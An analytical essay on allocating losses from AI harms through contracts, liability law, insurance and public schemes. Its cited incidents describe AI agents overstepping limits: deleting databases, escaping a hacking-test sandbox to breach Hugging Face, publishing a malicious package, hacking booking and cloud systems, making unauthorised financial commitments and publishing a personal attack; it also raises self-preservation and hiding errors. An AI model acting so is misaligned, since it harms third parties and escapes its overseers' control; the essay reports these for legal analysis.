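# Who should bear the losses from high-stakes AI: private contracts, regulation or the state

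## What it means to bear the residual loss

When an AI system causes harm, someone has to bear the loss. Who should do so is a question in law and economics that nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries faced before AI firms did. Firms can divide losses among themselves by contract and buy insurance against them. Courts can order one party to compensate another after an accident. Governments can write safety rules, promise public money for the largest losses, or run the hazardous activity themselves. The choice matters for safety as well as fairness to victims, because a party that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it.

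A single AI failure can involve several firms. In April 2026, an AI coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code with little supervision) deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reported that the deletion took nine seconds and that the agent was working in Cursor, a programming tool. The agent ran on Claude, a model from Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent met an obstacle in its task and then deleted a storage volume at Railway, a cloud host. Mallett's summary line mistakenly names Anthropic as the operator of Cursor, which a separate company makes. The mistake is understandable because the case involved four firms: PocketOS, Cursor's maker, Anthropic and Railway.

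Each of these firms had contracts with some of the others, and perhaps an insurer. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, treats the episode as a problem of finding the right insurance policy. But refunds, service credits and insurance payments rarely cover the whole cost of an accident, and somebody has to bear the rest.

### Residual loss

Economists explained why the remainder matters by studying profits. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Alchian and Demsetz asked why firms have owners. When people work as a team, it is hard to tell who contributed what, so each of them is tempted to slack. Someone has to watch the team, and that person needs a reason to do it well. Alchian and Demsetz's solution was to let the watcher keep whatever income is left after paying everyone else the agreed amount.

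In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) describe how most people who deal with an organisation have contracts that promise them a fixed payment, or one tied to a specific measure of performance. The difference between the organisation's uncertain income and these promised payments goes to a group they call residual claimants or residual risk bearers. In a large company these are the shareholders. Concentrating the uncertainty on one group saves everyone else from monitoring and renegotiating as risks change, and it gives that group an interest in lower costs.

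The same subtraction works for harm. If an accident causes a loss *L*, and contracts and insurance policies provide for payments *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, then

residual loss = *L* − (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + …).

The residual bearer is the party who keeps the gain or suffers the loss that is left over. Suppose an AI agent deletes a small booking firm's records, leaving the firm owing its customers $1,000,000. The tool's vendor refunds $20,000 in fees, the most its contract allows, and an insurer pays $400,000, the limit of the policy. The residual loss is $580,000, and the booking firm is nominally the residual bearer. But if the firm has only $300,000 in assets, its customers lose the remaining $280,000 and become residual bearers too.

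(Jensen and Meckling used "residual loss" in 1976 for something else. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates their definition, it is the value lost when an agent, the party who carries out a task, departs from what the principal, the party who delegated it, would have chosen, even after monitoring. The accident sense is the one that matters for liability.)

Fama and Jensen confined their analysis to private organisations based on voluntary contracts, in which residual bearers choose the role in return for the prospect of profit. A pedestrian or patient harmed by an AI system, or a company hacked by someone else's AI agent, has made no such bargain. They also bear whatever loss remains after others have paid, but the theory gives no reason to expect this to be a sensible allocation.

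### Residual control

Bearing the residual loss is different from holding the power to decide. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, define residual rights of control over an asset as the right to decide everything about it that the owner has not explicitly given away by contract. In their example, a publisher orders a certain number of copies from a printer, and news then arrives that makes a further print run profitable. The contract has no provision for one, so the owner of the press decides whether it happens. They also point out that ownership is separate from the method of payment, since a firm can pay a worker by the piece or by salary whoever owns the machine.

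Their model has two dates. On the first, two managers sign a contract and then make investments too complicated to write into it. On the second, events become clear, and each asset's owner may use it as he likes unless the two managers strike a new bargain. In the model, the new bargain always leads to an efficient use of the assets. But ownership determines how the managers divide the gain, and a manager who expects a small share invests less at the start.

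Precaution in AI looks much like this kind of investment. A developer's (the firm that builds the AI model) testing and a deployer's (the firm or public body that puts it to use) care over permissions and backups are hard to specify fully in advance. The reassuring part of the investment model, in which the parties bargain again once they know what has happened, applies less well to AI. People outside the contract take no part in that bargaining, and it can't undo harms such as a patient's death.

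Problems arise when one party bears the residual loss and another has residual control. Fama and Jensen expected decision-makers who bear little of the effect of their decisions to deviate from the interests of those who bear more of it, unless something checks them. In their account, large companies manage this split by having some people propose and carry out decisions while others approve them and monitor the results. Small firms usually avoid the split by making the decision-makers the owners, but then the owners cannot spread the risk and may turn down risky projects that would have lowered costs.

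An AI agent with broad permissions makes this arrangement somewhat harder to maintain, because it can propose an action and carry it out within seconds, and a human approver may never see it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) recommends for AI the separation that Fama and Jensen observed in companies, in which the process that proposes an action is not its only approver and auditor.

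His leading example is from July 2026, when an AI agent in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability escaped its test environment through an unknown vulnerability. It then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person directed the individual steps, but OpenAI had instructed the system to pursue advanced exploitation, had reduced its refusals of hacking requests, and had relied on containment that failed. OpenAI therefore had the relevant control, but Hugging Face bore the first losses and had to reconstruct roughly 17,600 actions over several days. Whether the party in control ends up paying for such losses depends on the law, on insurance and on that party's assets.

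### Three jobs for whoever bears the loss

An arrangement for bearing losses has three jobs to do.

1. Compensation: it pays the victims.
2. Care: it gives the party in control a reason to prevent harm.
3. Information: it produces knowledge about the risk, because someone who stands to lose money has to put a price on the danger and watch how it changes.

The job of providing information is the easiest to overlook. An insurer who covers AI agents needs to know how often they fail and what a failure costs, and few people now know either. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that earlier proposals for shifting AI risk took the model of losses as given. It tries to supply one by mapping an AI agent's observable behaviour, the deployment setting and the customer's exposure to the quantities needed for an insurance contract. If this works, deployers could learn something about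 their own systems from the premiums, which would otherwise be closer to guesses.

Compensating victims, encouraging care and revealing the size of the risk are separate jobs, and an arrangement can do some without the others. A state fund can compensate every victim in full but give the firm that caused the harm no reason to change. A fine gives that firm a reason to take care, but the money goes to the treasury, not to the victims. A firm that absorbs its own losses without disclosing them has every reason to take care, but outsiders don't learn how large the risk was. Someone who claims that "the market" or "the state" can handle AI losses may mean only one of these jobs, so it helps to ask which.

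### Why an AI system cannot be the residual bearer

An AI agent cannot bear the loss its action causes, because it owns nothing with which to compensate anyone. English law gives AI systems no legal personality, the status that allows a company to hold property and be sued. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a draft statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body of legal experts, concluded from this that an AI system cannot itself be legally responsible. The statement does not bind the courts. The final version, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, deals with non-deliberate harms. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes its position as largely unchanged: existing contract law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs outside contract) will govern most cases.

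Making an AI model bear the loss would also fail to encourage care, but for a different reason. A human operator who misuses authority can lose a job, a professional reputation or, in serious cases, liberty, and knows this before acting. DeBardeleben argues that an AI model has no career or standing to protect. Engineers can retrain it, restrict it or shut it down after an accident, but these are repairs to an artefact. Better foresight would not supply the missing incentive, because a system may predict that a looser setting will hide an error in a simulation and choose that setting anyway if its deployment rewards finished runs.

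A share of the profits cannot bring an AI agent into line as it might an employee. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that an AI agent can depart from its principal's wishes without any conflict of interest. An agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved because the written objective was incomplete.

DeBardeleben allows that developers could in principle build systems that have something to lose. He doubts this would be an improvement, since a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or conceal its defects.

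Some writers nonetheless want the law to apply directly to AI agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026) uses the hypothetical case of a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. It would be perverse if the law could hold only Wal-Mart liable and never the employee. The paper predicts similarly perverse results in an AI economy where the law can identify the people behind AI agents but not the agents themselves. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers AI systems with no human operator. A system that directs financial transactions or regulates a supply chain might keep running without oversight and become as hard to shut down as a bank that is too big to fail. The paper suggests that legal personality could help manage this risk.

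The Wal-Mart analogy seems weaker than it first appears, because the employee has wages and freedom to lose. *How to Count AIs* itself grants that targeting the human principal's incentives will often be useful. The case of the missing operator is harder to dismiss, since the victim may have nobody to sue. But in a discussion paper, the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gave reasons against granting AI systems legal personality. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that these include that AI systems could serve as "liability shields" for developers and that letting them hold funds would be complicated. It also reports that the Commission saw a need for some way to sanction an AI system that committed an offence.

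The funds are the crux, I think it is fair to say of the whole debate, because they have to come from somebody.

If a developer endows an AI legal person with $1 million and the AI then causes $50 million of harm, the developer loses its $1 million and the victims bear the other $49 million. Legal personality would have given the victims a defendant with little money, and would have capped the losses of the developer, the party in control.

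The loss therefore ends up with one of five parties, whose power to prevent it varies a great deal.

| Party | How the loss reaches it | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Damages, or an indemnity it has promised | Training, testing, refusals, updates |
| Deployer | Its own losses, and claims from customers and strangers | Permissions, supervision, backups |
| User | Contract terms that leave errors with the user | Instructions, checking of outputs |
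| Third party, with no contract with developer or deployer | No liable defendant, or one without assets | Usually nothing |
| Taxpayer | Rescues, clean-up, public health care | Rules, through the government |

*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk, but acknowledges that its model does not yield a unique liability rule. Contracts do not necessarily follow that principle. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) compared the terms of nine providers of AI coding tools and found that they consistently leave responsibility for correctness with the user. This makes sense when the user supervises closely, but less so when an AI agent makes a long series of changes by itself.

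### Four terms from liability and insurance

Negligence makes a party liable only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. If a deployer took every reasonable precaution, the victim bears the loss.

Strict liability makes a party pay for the harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable care. The victim still has to prove that the party caused the harm, but not that it was at fault.

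Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to take care when someone else will pay for the loss. A deployer has less reason to spend money on backups if its insurer covers every deleted database in full and charges the same premium whatever happens.

A party is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could order. The booking firm with $300,000 to meet $580,000 of claims is in this position, and it would lose the same $300,000 in a disaster ten times as large.

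Negligence and strict liability matter most to people outside the contract. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that where no contract addresses harm to third parties, they have to rely on the common law, which judges develop case by case, and may find no remedy there. Under the final UK statement, as reported in Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms downstream. The victim of such a harm would then have a claim only against the deployer, if at all.

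### What makes a deployment high-stakes

A deployment is high-stakes if it could cause losses that are large, irreversible, or borne by people who never agreed to the risk. Large losses can exceed the assets of everyone who might have to pay. Compensation is a poor substitute for preventing irreversible losses. People who never agreed to the risk had no chance to refuse it or to charge for bearing it.

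Similar errors can leave very different losses, depending on whether the damage can be reversed. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes, and it deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. Tom's Hardware reports that he recovered the files from Dropbox. The residual loss was some time and considerable irritation, which Baude, who had chosen the tool, bore himself without any need for a public scheme. Such a scheme may be needed if an AI agent corrupts hospital records and leads doctors to give patients the wrong drug, because restoring the records would not undo the harm, even if the underlying mistake were no more sophisticated.

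### The alternatives, and the order of the tests

Where private contracts place the loss badly, there are four main replacements or supplements.

- Rules set in advance require precautions before anyone deploys the system. They act on care directly, but compensate nobody unless the law adds a duty to pay.
- Compulsory insurance makes a firm show that money will be available. *Delegation Rights* suggests insurance or a bond as a condition of certifying high-risk providers.
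- A public backstop is a state commitment to pay losses above what private parties and insurers can carry. It secures compensation, and can create moral hazard if the firms pay nothing for it.
- Public operation puts the system itself in the hands of a public body. This changes who holds control, although taxpayers, who do not make the daily decisions, may still bear the loss.

None of these is free, and the failure of a contract does not establish that a public body would do better. It makes sense to begin with existing arrangements and move to larger interventions only when there is a specific reason to do so. For a given class of deployments, the questions run in this order:

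1. Who bears the loss now, under the contracts, policies and liability rules already in force?
2. Could a contract place it on the party in control? A sole residual bearer who can pay in full has, under certain conditions, the right incentive to take care.
3. How does the worst plausible loss compare with the assets behind it?
4. Can insurers carry what those assets cannot, and will their prices and monitoring make the system safer?
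5. Must rules apply before deployment, because payment afterwards would come too late or influence too little?
6. If some losses still exceed private capacity, what public backstop would pay for them, and on what terms?
7. Would the state do better to run the system itself?

The right way to allocate losses can differ within a single deployment. A hospital and its software vendor may agree by contract who pays for an ordinary billing error, but the risk that the same system will injure patients calls for rules set in advance and compulsory insurance.

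## Find out who bears the loss now

The person or firm that a loss hits first bears it unless they can make someone else pay. If they have a contract with a firm further up the supply chain, its clauses usually limit how much they can recover. If they don't, they depend on tort law, and have to identify a defendant, prove a claim and hope that the defendant has money. One accident often raises both problems. For example, an AI agent that ruins a deployer's records may also harm the deployer's customers and people who have no contract with any firm in the chain.

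The chain can include more than the developer, deployer and user. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, also includes the firms that supply an AI agent's tools, the platform for building it or the finished product. Each probably has its own contract terms.

### The clauses that move a loss

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover business use of its models, cap the damages either side owes the other at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement has a similar cap, based on the 12 months before the event that caused the loss. A hospital therefore has the same cap as an advertising agency that pays the same fees, although fees depend on how much a customer uses the model and are a poor guide to how much damage the model could do.

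Both contracts also exclude some kinds of loss altogether. Anthropic's list includes lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data, which make up most of what a firm loses when an AI agent deletes its database. As far as the law permits, these limits apply to negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract, even for losses that Anthropic could foresee.

Exceptions restore some of this liability. OpenAI's limits do not protect a party that acts with gross negligence or wilful misconduct, whereas Anthropic's terms make an exception only for indemnities (promises to pay if an outsider sues the other party). OpenAI's customers can also claim lost profits if OpenAI breaches its promised security measures, but the cap still applies, so a customer whose data leaks could receive no more than a year's fees.

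A customer may struggle to recover even that much, because it must show that the developer broke a promise or was careless. Anthropic supplies outputs "as is" and does not warrant that they are accurate. OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, but the customer alone is responsible for judging whether an output suits the customer's purpose.

The newest clauses cover AI agents. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, make users responsible for the actions that its agentic features take on their behalf, including purchases. Users must also provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. Beta features come without indemnity, and the Services Agreement excludes all liability for them. Customers therefore have the least protection when they use the products with the shortest track record, although they are free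 not to use them.

Both developers promise to defend customers against claims that their models infringe intellectual property, and the cap does not apply to this promise. Neither makes a similar promise to a customer whose AI agent injures someone or breaks into a computer.

OpenAI's customers must also indemnify it against outsiders' claims related to the applications they build, again without a cap. If someone harmed by a deployer's product sues OpenAI, the deployer could have to pay OpenAI's damages and legal fees in full. OpenAI's own liability to the deployer for the same accident would normally be capped at a year's fees for the service. Anthropic's indemnity clause is narrower. It covers claims related to the customer's inputs and to uses that break Anthropic's rules. A deployer that followed the rules has a decent argument that Anthropic should bear the claim, but every instruction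 to an AI agent is an input, and an arbitrator could read the clause broadly.

### A worked example

Suppose a delivery firm pays a developer $60,000 a year for the model behind its AI agent, which schedules refrigerated shipments of medicine. The agent makes a mistake that spoils a weekend's shipments. The firm's customers lose stock worth $1.5 million. The firm spends $300,000 on recovery and loses $600,000 in profit. Together they lose $2.4 million.

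The developer owes at most $60,000, or 2.5% of the total. If the delivery firm has to compensate its customers in full, it bears the other $2.34 million before any insurance. But if its own terms and conditions limit customers' claims to $500,000 in total, the customers bear $1 million themselves.

Now suppose a patient takes one of the spoiled doses, sues the developer and wins $800,000. Under an indemnity like OpenAI's, the developer can recover this sum from the delivery firm.

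| Terms that apply | Developer bears | Delivery firm bears | Customers bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's cap only | $60,000 | $2,340,000 | $0 |
| Delivery firm caps its customers' claims too | $60,000 | $1,340,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Patient also wins $800,000, and the indemnity applies | $60,000 | $2,140,000 | $1,000,000 |

The total in the bottom row is $3.2 million, and the developer still pays less than 2% of it. This assumes the delivery firm can pay. If the firm goes bankrupt, the indemnity is worth very little and the developer bears most of the patient's award.

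There is a case for capping developers' liability. Developers shape a model's basic behaviour but, as IMDA notes, have limited insight into how customers will use it. A developer with unlimited liability might have to charge an advertising agency for the risks of a hospital's use. Contracts can also include terms that fit the risk better. IMDA gives the example of a company whose AI agents buy goods and whose staff review the purchases once a week. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within that week.

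It is less clear how many deployers can negotiate at all. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) assume that developers and deployers are usually corporations in a good position to bargain. But the lawyers IMDA consulted worried that stronger parties would disclaim responsibility and leave the risk to those further down the chain. A bank can probably get a developer to change its standard terms, whereas a small booking firm will accept them as written.

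### When the user pays

An AI agent can also commit its user to a deal. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a New York Times report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to find him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He told the organisers he couldn't pay. They threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid almost €4,000 to attend. No court decided who was responsible, so the user and the organisers divided the loss.

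If such a dispute did reach court, the user might have to honour the deal. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that two computer programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine, an exchange, had lost access to outside prices because it failed to update its security credentials. The court upheld the trades. The majority asked whether the other side's programmer had known of the mistake when writing the program. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader could have thought the price was genuine.

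The majority's test is hard to apply to AI agents, because these agents make choices that no programmer has contemplated. The dissenting judge's test would handle this better, but IMDA points out that it would leave businesses less certain about which transactions will stand.

Many of these disputes will never reach a court. Both developers' business terms send disputes to arbitration, and Anthropic's customers also give up the right to join a class action. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside Europe, also provide for arbitration. Arbitration can be quicker than a lawsuit, but it is usually private, so other deployers and their insurers learn little about how often AI agents fail or what the failures cost.

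### Losses that no contract reaches

Hugging Face's loss in July 2026 did not arise from anything it had bought from OpenAI, so OpenAI's liability caps and disclaimers don't determine who pays for it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own AI agents had probably carried it out. A victim without a contract cannot claim from anyone until somebody works out where the attack came from.

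OpenAI has acknowledged the part its AI agents played, but that doesn't commit it to paying for the damage. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, published in August, reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident. It mentions no payment to Hugging Face. The states could investigate under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws, but any penalty they won might not go to the company that had to clean up.

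Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

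These incidents ought to be relatively easy for tort law. The developer was also the deployer, and no customer or user stood between it and the victims. A misconfigured test looks like ordinary carelessness, which courts are used to judging. But the type of loss may be a problem. Victims spend money investigating the breach and rebuilding their systems, but nobody is injured, and common-law courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. A victim could therefore have strong evidence of carelessness and still recover little.

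Other strangers have lost too little to make a claim worthwhile. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. A lawsuit would have cost that person far more than the missed class was worth.

Reputational harm falls somewhere in between. Yao discusses a software maintainer who, in February 2026, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent. The maintainer reported that the agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent's operator had given it broad freedom to blog and reportedly did not read the post before it went up.

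### Negligence when nobody expected the harm

In May 2026, IMDA's working group of more than 20 lawyers published a hypothetical case much like the Australian one. Alice uses an AI assistant from Company Y and tells it to ask her before taking any high-impact action. She asks it to book a popular class when places open at midnight. Her details are in a document stored with Z, a cloud provider that is down for maintenance. The assistant hacks into Z, causing further downtime and exposing other people's data, which thieves then use. Its written reasoning shows that it would normally have consulted Alice but could not reach her while she slept.

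Z and the people whose data leaked have no contract with the developer. To win in negligence, they would have to prove four things.

1. Duty: the defendant owed them a duty of care. The group thought that harm to strangers was foreseeable, but that the relationship might not be close enough. A duty to Z could amount to a duty to the whole world.
2. Breach: the defendant took less care than it should have. The developer could have trained the model to follow instructions more reliably, and Company Y could have tested it and added approval steps. Alice had given sensible instructions. Asking her to watch the AI agent constantly would be a heavy burden for a layperson.
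3. Causation: this lack of care caused the loss. The AI agent's written reasoning is tempting evidence, but it may not be an accurate account of how the model reached its decision.
4. Remoteness: the type of harm was reasonably foreseeable.

The unpredictability of AI agents does not usually defeat the fourth point, because the law generally requires only that the defendant could foresee the type of harm, not the way it happened. A company that lets an AI agent trade on its behalf should expect that the agent could cause financial losses. It does not matter that the company never imagined the agent would steal from other people's accounts.

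Some members of the group still thought that hacking a cloud provider was an abnormal escalation for a personal assistant. Others replied that everyone knows AI agents behave unexpectedly, so developers and users have accepted that risk. Even if this makes the harm foreseeable, it doesn't establish breach, because a developer can know its product is unpredictable and still take every precaution a court would consider reasonable.

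The group recognised that the hack might happen even if everyone in the chain took reasonable care. Negligence law would then leave the loss with Z and the people whose data leaked. Most of the group still believed that existing law could handle many cases involving AI agents. Some members were more pessimistic about evidence, because a claimant may find it nearly impossible to identify what went wrong inside a model.

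The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement likewise relies mainly on existing law. According to Solicitors Journal, the statement also covers vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule is hard to apply directly to AI systems, though it can apply when an employee uses one carelessly.

That may make firms harder to hold liable when they replace staff with AI agents. An employer is liable if an employee carelessly deletes a client's records, but if an AI agent deletes them, a victim without a contract may have to prove that the firm itself was careless. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that holding firms to the same standard in both cases would stop them from using an AI system's autonomy as an excuse, and might discourage some layoffs.

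In the United States, claimants will also depend heavily on negligence law. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its AI, while the standards for each are still developing. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies to improve, as it has in computer security.

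Claimants might not always need to understand the model to prove fault. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Axios that a court could infer it from the circumstances if, for example, an autonomous car ran a red light. Such an inference seems less helpful for AI agents that do office work, because deleting a database is sometimes what the user wanted, while running a red light is almost always wrong.

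Yao proposes using the interaction log to find where an AI agent departed from what its user had authorised. In the Davos case, Heyneman's instructions covered arranging meetings but probably not making a $31,000 commitment. Yao concedes that a request for broad outreach can be read either way. A California law, AB 316, prevents developers and users from relying on an AI system's autonomy as a complete defence, but it does not settle how they should divide the loss.

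Product liability, the main alternative to negligence, makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, often without proof of carelessness. OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits over wrongful death, mental distress and other alleged harms. Claimants have also brought strict liability and negligence claims against Character Technologies, which runs AI companions. Nguyen and colleagues note that no US state has enacted strict liability for AI products. They also point out that Justice Traynor argued in a 1944 California case that a manufacturer can insure against the risk of injury and spread the cost among its customers, and that this argument would fit most AI companies.

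### Strict liability in the European Union

The EU has gone further. According to Solicitors Journal, its revised Product Liability Directive treats software and AI systems as products and makes their manufacturers strictly liable for damage caused by defects. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

The Directive also covers companies that supply a defective component, so a model developer could be liable for a fault in another firm's product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from its importer or authorised representative. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. No company can use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, so a cap like Anthropic's would be no defence against such a claim.

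But the Directive covers a limited range of losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The Directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. Someone whose AI assistant deletes family photographs could have a claim, but PocketOS, Hugging Face and the person who lost a place in a fitness class could not. The Directive would therefore have done little for the main victims of the AI agents that made news in 2026, though it will matter much more if AI systems begin to injure people.

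Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their loss. If they present a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely. These rules address the concern of the pessimists in Singapore, because victims no longer need to pinpoint what went wrong inside the model.

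Manufacturers generally have a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. An AI developer might try to use this defence after an unusual failure. The developer would have to explain why its own warnings that the model can behave unexpectedly don't show that it knew of the problem.

A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people and companies that sue on the basis of fault. The European Commission's 2022 draft would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's behaviour. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Companies harmed by someone else's AI agent must therefore rely on each member state's ordinary fault rules.

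### How jurors divide the blame

Even when the law allows a claim, someone has to decide how much each party was at fault, and in American negligence cases that is often a jury. Many states reduce the victim's compensation by the victim's own share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues asked what happens when jurors blame the AI system, which cannot pay.

The researchers recruited 199 people in the United States online and gave each two of four stories. The stories involved a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

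In the first round, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one of their stories. They blamed it in about 37% of answers about the deleted data and 40% of those about the manuscript, but in fewer than 16% of answers about the other two stories.

The researchers called it leakage when the AI system's share went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. If the deployer had absorbed the AI system's share, the deployer would have had 55%. Instead, the participant's second split was 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user.

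Suppose the victim in this case lost $100,000. If the deployer took on the AI system's share, the victim would be entitled to $90,000. Under the second answer, the victim would be entitled to $75,000. Under several liability, where each defendant pays only its own share, the deployer would owe $30,000 of that and the user $45,000. If the user had no money, the victim would collect $30,000 and bear the other $70,000.

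The rate of leakage depends on the baseline. If the deployer is expected to absorb the AI system's whole share, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system (73%). But this measure would also count anyone who merely scaled up everybody else's share in proportion. After allowing for that, the researchers found leakage in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The lower figure seems a better guide to whether people shift blame towards victims and users. Even this may be too high, because no comparison group answered twice with the AI system still included, and some people may simply have been inconsistent.

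In the last round, participants learned how their percentages would affect what each party paid. Some learned about rules with sharp thresholds, such as one that gives victims nothing if they are at least 50% at fault. Participants told about such a rule moved a party across its threshold in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had not been told. One participant reduced the victim's share of fault from 50% to 49% while giving nearly the same explanation as before.

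Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators should consider joint and several liability for deployers and users who fail to take reasonable care with generative AI. The victim could recover the full award from either one. In the example above, the deployer would have to pay $75,000 if the user had no money. The researchers think jurors would be unlikely to invent fault to make a wealthy deployer pay, because few participants changed their answers when they saw the financial consequences. But the participants answered alone, without deliberating as a jury would. Joint and several liability also would not restore the $15,000 that the victim in the example lost by taking on more of the blame.

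## Test whether a contract could place the loss on the party in control

Developers' standard terms leave most losses with parties further down the chain, but firms can write other contracts. Under certain conditions, a contract that makes the party in control pay for all losses gives it exactly the right incentive to take care. An AI deployment can fail these conditions in several ways, and it is usually possible to tell which before anything goes wrong.

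### One party bears the whole loss

Suppose a single firm decides how much care goes into a deployment. Call its level of care *e* and the cost of that care *c*(*e*). An accident would cause a loss *L*, and its probability *p*(*e*) falls as the firm takes more care. If the firm bears the whole loss, it does best to choose the *e* that minimises

*c*(*e*) + *p*(*e*)*L*.

This is also the total cost to society, since nobody else loses anything. The firm spends on care until another dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar. A planner who counted everybody's losses would stop at the same point.

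Suppose a booking firm would lose $1 million if an AI agent deleted its records. The chance of this in a given year is 5% without backups, 1% with daily backups that cost $10,000, and 0.5% with hourly backups that cost $25,000. The expected loss plus the cost of backups is then $50,000 without backups, $20,000 with daily ones and $30,000 with hourly ones. A party that controls the backups and bears the whole loss would choose daily ones. If it bore only a tenth of the loss, it would expect to pay $5,000 without backups and $11,000 with daily ones, so it would choose not to make any.

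A contract can move a loss to the party in control, even if the loss first falls on someone else. If the vendor runs the backups, it could promise to pay for all lost records and charge an extra $20,000 a year. This fee covers the vendor's costs, and the booking firm gets rid of an expected loss of $50,000. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) describes the general case, in which the principal in effect rents the whole activity to the agent for a fixed sum. A risk-neutral agent who keeps whatever is left then chooses the efficient level of effort.

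If a contract places the loss on the agent in control, the principal does not need to watch the agent or even know what good precautions look like. An owner who pays for his own mistakes has the same incentive to take care without a contract. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a New York Times story about a company head who used AI tools to run a sales site and handle customer service. When the software quoted the wrong prices, he honoured them, and he kept testing it to prevent more errors.

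The result depends on five assumptions.

- The party can pay *L* in full and is risk-neutral, which means that it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million like a certain loss of $1 million.
- Everyone the accident could hurt has a contract with the party or can make it pay in some other way.
- If the contract depends on how much care the party took, a court can find that out.
- The contract covers every event that matters.
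- Nobody else's care affects the risk.

A deployment can fail this test solely because the party in control doesn't have enough money to cover the loss, but the other assumptions can fail even when everyone involved is rich.

### People outside the contract

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing and the law is clear about who has which rights, the parties will reach an efficient outcome whoever is liable. For example, a company's AI agent might leak the personal details of 10,000 strangers, at an expected loss of $50 each. A $100,000 precaution would prevent this $500,000 expected loss. If the company is liable, it will buy the precaution to save money. If it isn't, the strangers could pay the company $10 each to buy it. The liability rule determines who pays for the precaution, but the strangers are equally safe either way.

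In practice the strangers don't know that they are the people at risk. Even if they did, each would prefer to let the others pay, and organising 10,000 people would probably cost more than the precaution. The company will therefore take the precaution only if the law makes it pay for enough of the harm.

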